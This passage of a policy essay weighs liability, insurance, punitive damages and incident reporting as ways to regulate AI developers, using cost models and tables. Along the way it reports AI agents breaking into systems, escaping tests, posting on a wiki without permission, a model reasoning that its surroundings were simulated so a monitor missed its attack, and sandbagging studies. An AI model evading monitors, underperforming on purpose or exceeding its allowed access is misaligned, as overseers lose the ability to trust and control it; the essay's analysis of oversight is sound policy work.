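Liability can help prevent injuries like those alleged in *Garcia* and *Raine*, where a regulator would struggle to specify in advance how a chatbot should answer every distressed teenager, but it is a weak defence against mass killing. Shavell concluded that it often makes sense to use liability and regulation together, since neither corrects all the faults of the other.

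Developers know the most about their own models, but this is also a weaker argument for liability than it appears, because the experiments on test awareness show that developers often don't know how their models will behave outside tests. The threat of damages can lead a company to use what it knows and to look for more, but the company still can't run a test that nobody has invented.

### Defendants who cannot pay

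A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a start-up with $200 million in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up's expected loss is only $200,000 (0.001 × $200 million). Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend only up to $200,000 a year to remove the risk, even though removing it is worth $10 million a year. Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem".

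Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt. The company blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it said these costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to generate enough cash. The lawsuits were therefore not clearly the main cause.

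Anyone with an unpaid claim against the company now has to share its remaining assets with the other creditors. Disney's opening bid for those assets was $20 million, well below the company's debts, although insurance might cover some claims.

*Garcia* also shows how plaintiffs can reduce this problem. The court let claims against Google proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product and knowingly assisted Character Technologies. In 2024 Google had agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's technology and rehire its founders. A company that profits from a risky start-up has more reason to check its safety if it might have to pay for the harm. But if such liability spread too widely, ordinary cloud providers could refuse to serve small developers.

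Lawmakers could instead require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and charge more for dangerous models because they would have to pay the claims, and the prospect of lower premiums would encourage developers to produce good propensity tests. This works only for losses that an insurer can cover, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

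### Punitive damages for uninsurable risks

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, tries to make liability work even for such catastrophes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nobody could collect damages after the worst disasters, so Weil would charge for the risk of them earlier, when a related but smaller accident produces a lawsuit. The court would add punitive damages even if the developer had not acted maliciously or recklessly. In simplified form:

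punitive damages per case = (probability of the catastrophe × its cost) / expected number of smaller cases

If releasing a model created a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected cost would be $100 million. If the same danger would produce four smaller accidents on average, each should lead to $25 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. A developer that expected these payments would have a financial reason to reduce the catastrophic risk.

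Weil's proposal works only if the smaller accident provides evidence about the larger danger. Cases like *Raine* provide little evidence about the risk of an engineered pandemic. The Hugging Face break-in would be a much better candidate, because the same failure of control could do far more damage with a more capable model. Under the proposal, a lawsuit still starts with an incident, but the model's propensities and capabilities largely determine the size of the damages.

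A serious objection is that the damages depend on a probability nobody can estimate well. If the estimate in the example was wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the award could be anywhere from $2.5 million to $250 million. Juries would hear experts disagree about the chance of an event that has never happened. Weil can reply that ignoring the risk amounts to estimating it at zero, which is probably worse. That is a good reason to charge something, but it does little to help a court choose the amount.

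The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If an intrusion caused $100,000 of damage, that guideline would allow less than $1 million, a small fraction of the $25 million in the example. The Court has sometimes let judges consider harm that could have occurred, as in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), but charging one developer for a possible global catastrophe would extend that idea much further.

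The proposal also works only if a smaller accident comes first. If a model's first serious failure is the catastrophe, no earlier case will have led to damages. Larger awards would give companies more reason to conceal incidents. A bankrupt developer could not pay them, which is partly why Weil also supports compulsory insurance. A victim in Hugging Face's position could also settle privately for a modest sum, and then no court would calculate the larger award.

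## What each trigger costs to measure and what it rewards

A developer usually decides how hard to look for the fact that would trigger a duty. It chooses how long to run a capability test, which situations to try and how much of its own traffic to search. The table compares the triggers on these and other practical points.

| | Capability | Propensity | Incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it can fire | Before release, even during training | Before release, for situations that testers have thought of | After an event, once somebody notices it |
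| What somebody must measure | The model's best performance when testers try hard to bring it out | How often the model does something in stated situations | Detected events, and the number of tasks monitored |
| Who holds the data | The developer, plus any outsiders it lets in | The developer, plus outsiders with scenarios of their own | The developer and the victims; often nobody, for downloaded models |
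| Typical miss | A skill that appears only in longer or better-equipped attempts | Misconduct in a situation that no test included, or that the model avoids when it suspects a test | An event that nobody notices, or a first event that is already a catastrophe |
| Typical false alarm | A skilled model that would never have caused harm | Misconduct that occurs only in contrived tests | An authorised test that looks like an attack |
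| Cheapest way to game it | Test with too little effort | Train on scenarios like those in the test | Keep few records and don't search them |

Everything in the last row can happen without anyone being dishonest. A tester may stop early to save money, an engineer may train a model on a scenario because it exposed a real fault, and a company may delete old logs to free up storage.

### When looking pays

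A small model describes the developer's choice. Looking pays when

*F* + *H* > *qD* + *S*

- *q* is the chance that looking finds the trigger met.
- *D* is the cost of the duty that follows.
- *S* is the cost of the search.
- *F* is the expected penalty for not looking, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.
- *H* is the developer's own losses that it expects to avoid by finding out.

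Suppose *q* is 0.3 and *D* is $200 million, perhaps because the duty delays a release by several weeks. A developer that looks then faces an expected cost of *qD*, or $60 million, on top of the cost of the search. The model includes harm to other people only where lawsuits or departing customers turn it into the developer's own loss.

The next table adds invented figures for *S* and *H*, and works out how large the expected penalty has to be.

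| $ million | Capability | Propensity | Incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the duty (*qD*) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of the search (*S*) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Own losses avoided (*H*) | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Expected penalty needed (*F*) | More than 51 | More than 35 | More than 43 |

*H* is lowest for capability because most of the damage from criminal misuse of a model falls on the criminals' victims. It is highest for propensity because an agent that ignores its limits often causes trouble first for the developer and its customers. Finding an incident early can stop it from growing, but some damage has already happened.

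The search costs far less than the expected duty in every column, so cheaper tests would hardly change the decision to search. But if the duty *D* cost only $20 million, *qD* would be $6 million, and searching would be worth its cost under all three triggers, even without a penalty. This is Karnofsky's argument about costly thresholds in numerical form.

Penalties can also change a company's decision if they are large enough. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small. The EU's AI Act allows a $300 million fine for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, which would be enough in the capability column if the chance of paying it exceeded 17%. Shavell's work on liability implies that such a fine would do much less to deter a start-up that could never pay it.

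The model probably underestimates how much testing companies do. They run many capability tests anyway because their staff care about safety and customers pay for capable models. But those reasons are weakest for the last, most expensive testing effort, which might change a result from below the threshold to above it.

### Capability tests and effort

For capability, the choice is usually between a weak test and a strong one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much this matters by varying the number of tokens a model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours. AISI also tested models on a simulated network attack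 that it estimates would take an expert 20 hours, and none could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

An example from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* shows how this could affect a trigger. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens might succeed in 30% with 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points. There are about 4.6 doublings between 2 million and 50 million, so each would add about 5.4 points:

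| Token limit | Success rate | Above a threshold of 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | No |
| 10 million | 17.5% | No |
| 50 million | 30% | Yes |

The stronger test adds little to computing costs. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its suite would cost about $3,550. Suppose a weak test has a 10% chance of finding that the threshold is met and a strong test has a 30% chance. A developer that chooses the strong test spends a few thousand dollars more on computing and adds $40 million to the expected cost of its duties (0.2 × $200 million).

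A law could specify a minimum number of tokens, but no single number suits every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with token limits up to a thousand times the usual ones. Scores on some benchmarks were still rising well beyond the usual limit, while AISI notes that every model levelled off within it on a set of medical questions. Newer models also gained more from a larger limit, so a test that was adequate for last year's model could miss a dangerous skill in this year's.

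It would be better to require developers to keep raising the limit until the score stops rising, and to publish the whole curve. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the same point about academic papers, arguing that a capability claim that doesn't explain how testers elicited the capability is only a claim about a testing configuration. The requirement would need a spending cap, since some curves may rise for a very long time. Results should also have an expiry date, because criminals will be able to afford longer attempts than the testers could as computing gets cheaper.

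Models could also underperform on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which testers could not reliably identify models that researchers had trained to underperform. Further training restored those models' full performance, but it sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score does not prove that the lower one was deliberate. This matters less for a trigger than for an accusation, because a regulator that wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score either way. But models that resisted testing for reasons of their own might respond differently from the ones in the exercise.

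A capability trigger gives developers one useful incentive, because they can avoid the duty honestly by leaving dangerous skills out of their models. They will be reluctant to leave out a skill that customers want, as they do with finding software flaws.

### Training for a propensity test

A developer that fails a propensity test can train the model further and try again. The rule should encourage this, provided the training also improves behaviour outside the test.

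Training that reduces misconduct on one test sometimes doesn't reduce it on others. In May 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which it trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in its blackmail study. The model then misbehaved less often in the study's own scenarios, but not on separate measures that the researchers had kept out of the training. Anthropic called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

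Suppose training of this kind costs $10 million and cuts *q* from 0.3 to 0.03. The expected duty falls from $60 million to $6 million. Testing then costs $21 million in total, including the training and the search, which is less than the $30 million of losses in the propensity column. The developer therefore has a financial reason to run the test, and the regulator receives an accurate report of a low rate, though that rate means little.

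Developers can also do this by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are many ways to put training pressure on behaviour that a company meant to reserve for measurement. Training on traps set to catch misconduct, or on similar examples, might teach a model to recognise tests. An honest developer could then unknowingly report a misleading score, and a penalty for cheating would not prevent that.

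The same research by Anthropic also found that training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved its alignment even though this material was very different from the test. A rule that judged models on scenarios unlike any in their training would reward this kind of training.

Supplying such scenarios may be worth the effort, because a propensity trigger gives honest developers the best incentive of the three. A developer can avoid the duty by making a capable model behave better before anyone is hurt, and can still sell the model's skills.

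### Incidents that nobody looks for

An incidence trigger rewards companies for preventing incidents, but also for failing to notice them. Even a company that searches for incidents can miss some. Anthropic's first search, in July, found three attacks on real systems but overlooked a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those records in August while gathering files for METR, and they included a fourth attack, from January.

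Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. If each review cost 10 cents, the second stage cost about $920,000, far less than a $60 million expected duty. Knowing which records to include was the difficult part.

Outsiders sometimes find an incident first. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode,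 and 11 days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary process for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had broken any rule. Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required it to disclose the episode. The European Commission had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the company had signed the EU's code, which sets reporting deadlines. It also acknowledged that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's categories cleanly.

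Whether a developer looks for incidents depends partly on the chance that outsiders will expose them. If outsiders would discover a share *r* of the incidents that a search would find, a developer that doesn't look still expects to pay *r* × $60 million for the duty, and this counts towards *F*. In the incidence column, where the penalty has to exceed $43 million, looking is cheaper if outsiders would find more than about 72% of incidents. That is plausible for robotaxis but much less so for AI agents.

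For models that people download, there may be no developer with logs to search. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that these models and the agents built on them urgently need independent incident reporting. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a computer worm could use freely available models, running on local machines, to change its tactics for each new device it attacks. If somebody released such a worm anonymously, there would be no obvious person or company to fine for failing to look for incidents.

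### Aviation's near-miss reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain weeks earlier. According to NASA (2017), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, heard about the near miss at the time but had no way to share it with TWA and other airlines.

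NASA and the FAA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 to collect and pass on such warnings. NASA runs it because NASA cannot punish pilots. In the model, the limited immunity for prompt reports lowers *D* and gives the pilot an extra reason to report.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes using the system after mishearing a controller. Another radio call had drowned out part of the instruction, so Accascina heard permission to enter restricted airspace when the controller had said to stay out. Nobody was hurt, but the same confusion could have led to a collision on another day. Without the protection, reporting the mistake would have meant volunteering evidence of a violation that might not otherwise have been pursued.

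NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System processed its 500,000th report shortly before its 25th anniversary in 2001 (*The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*), and the total has since passed 2 million (NASA, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*). This is strong evidence that confidentiality and limited immunity can produce candid reports.

The evidence that the reports prevented crashes is much weaker. Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, and no one ran a comparison without the reporting system. NASA researchers write in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that a version for medicine has contributed to patient safety, but its effect is equally hard to separate from other changes in hospitals.

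The news organisation InvestigateWest found that NASA received about five times as many reports through the system as it made public, partly because its budget limited how many it could examine in depth. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* observes that many reports in such systems only remind people of well-known hazards that are difficult to avoid, and that the money spent on reporting might do more good if it went to safety improvements. For AI, this suggests asking for detailed reports mainly about new kinds of failure, and counting the familiar ones.

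Near misses can also encourage complacency. *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) quotes risk analysts who found that airlines may treat an averted collision as proof that their safety systems work. An AI company whose filter stops an agent from attacking a stranger could make the same mistake. A report should cover both the filter's success and the agent's attempt to attack.

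The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a similar exchange for AI incidents called SAFE. Accascina objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since the participating organisations would run it and governments would be "non-controlling observers". A harder problem, raised in a reader's comment on the article, is that an AI oversight body would often know only what companies volunteered, whereas air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it.

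It is more promising to copy NASA's practice of accepting reports from individual pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. An engineer at an AI company doesn't bear the $200 million cost of a duty, so the engineer might report something the company would not. In May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. If its members could have reported this confidentially to a public body with technical staff, those staff could have asked questions before July. Such a system would have to protect employees from being fired and from being sued for revealing trade secrets.

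### Who should do the searching

A law could require outside tests so that developers don't decide how much effort goes into testing. But a developer that controls the timetable can still weaken an independent test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often get limited access, little information and days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

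Deeper access would reduce both misses and false alarms. It could include permission to train the model further, which restored hidden performance in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues. Testers who can only send questions cannot do this. Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks and takes staff time to supervise the testers. Charnock and colleagues think precautions from other industries can probably handle both problems, and suggest adjusting the level of access to the circumstances. A minor update might need only ordinary queries, while a large jump in ability might justify full access to the model's internals.

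A law could require developers to search their records for incidents. The federal guidance of October 2026 already recommends tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis, as Hoefer notes, but it is voluntary. If the duty to search were vague, a developer could meet it with a poor search. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious of the attacks it studied. Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

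Inspectors could check how well a developer searches for incidents by planting realistic fake ones in its records. If they planted 100 and the developer found 60, its reported totals would probably be far too low. This test would be less informative about kinds of incident that nobody had yet imagined.

Searching live traffic is even more useful, because it can prevent harm as well as count it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In later tests, Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the earlier attacks.

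### Changing the costs

Another approach is to leave the search to developers and change what they gain or lose by searching. The table applies several rules to the capability example, in which *H* is $10 million and the search costs $1 million.

| Rule | Cost of not looking, *F* + *H* ($ million) | Cost of looking, *qD* + *S* ($ million) | Does looking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 61 | No |
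| One-in-four chance of a $300 million fine | 85 | 61 | Yes |
| Duty in steps, no penalty | 10 | 23 | No |
| Duty in steps, expected penalty of $15 million | 25 | 23 | Yes |
| "Cannot rule out" counts as met | 210 | 61 | Yes |

In the stepped version, a first warning sign requires the developer to spend only $10 million, on closer monitoring and better tests. The other $190 million is due only if those tests confirm the danger, which has a 10% chance overall. The expected cost is then $22 million (0.3 × $10 million + 0.1 × $190 million), so a much smaller penalty is enough. But the expensive safeguards start later, and the developer is again tempted to avoid finding evidence of danger at the second step, where most of the cost is.

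Safe harbours also reduce *D*. They suit incidents better than capability findings, because a capability finding mainly brings the developer delay and security work, which a safe harbour can't remove. They should also cover corrections made promptly. In July Anthropic described its models' attacks as closer to operational failures, and in September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. A rule that punished companies for errors in their first account would encourage them to wait until they were certain.

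IAPS suggests that developers pay a deposit to join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. If the deposit were $80 million and a developer that avoided searching had a 60% chance of losing it, that would add $48 million to *F*, enough to give the developer a financial reason to search in the incidence column. Someone would still have to judge good faith, and a deposit this large would keep small developers out unless it rose with revenue.

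Treating "cannot rule out" as meeting the trigger gives developers the strongest incentive to investigate. A developer that does nothing owes the full $200 million, so even an expensive search is worth paying for. The EU's new liability directive similarly presumes that a product is defective if its maker withholds evidence.

This rule still gives developers a financial reason to test poorly. A weak capability test with a 10% chance of triggering the duty costs the developer about $21 million in total, compared with $61 million for a strong one. The rule therefore needs a standard for what counts as ruling something out, preferably one that experts agree on before anyone sees the results. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) make early agreement a condition of any usable capability threshold. They also warn that an overly strict test can restrict models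 unnecessarily and make people distrust it when a real danger appears.

The incentive to test also weakens as models improve. If *q* reaches 0.95, testing costs $191 million and saves only $19 million overall. A developer might then reasonably skip most of the testing and accept the duty. The public would get the safeguards, but nobody would learn how far above the threshold the model was, or whether the safeguards were strong enough for it.

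The rule needs to be narrower for propensity and incidence. A developer can almost never rule out a behaviour that occurs once in a million tasks, so applying the rule literally would put every model under the duty permanently. A workable version would presume that the trigger was met only if the developer had not completed a specified set of scenarios or could not produce the records the law required it to keep.
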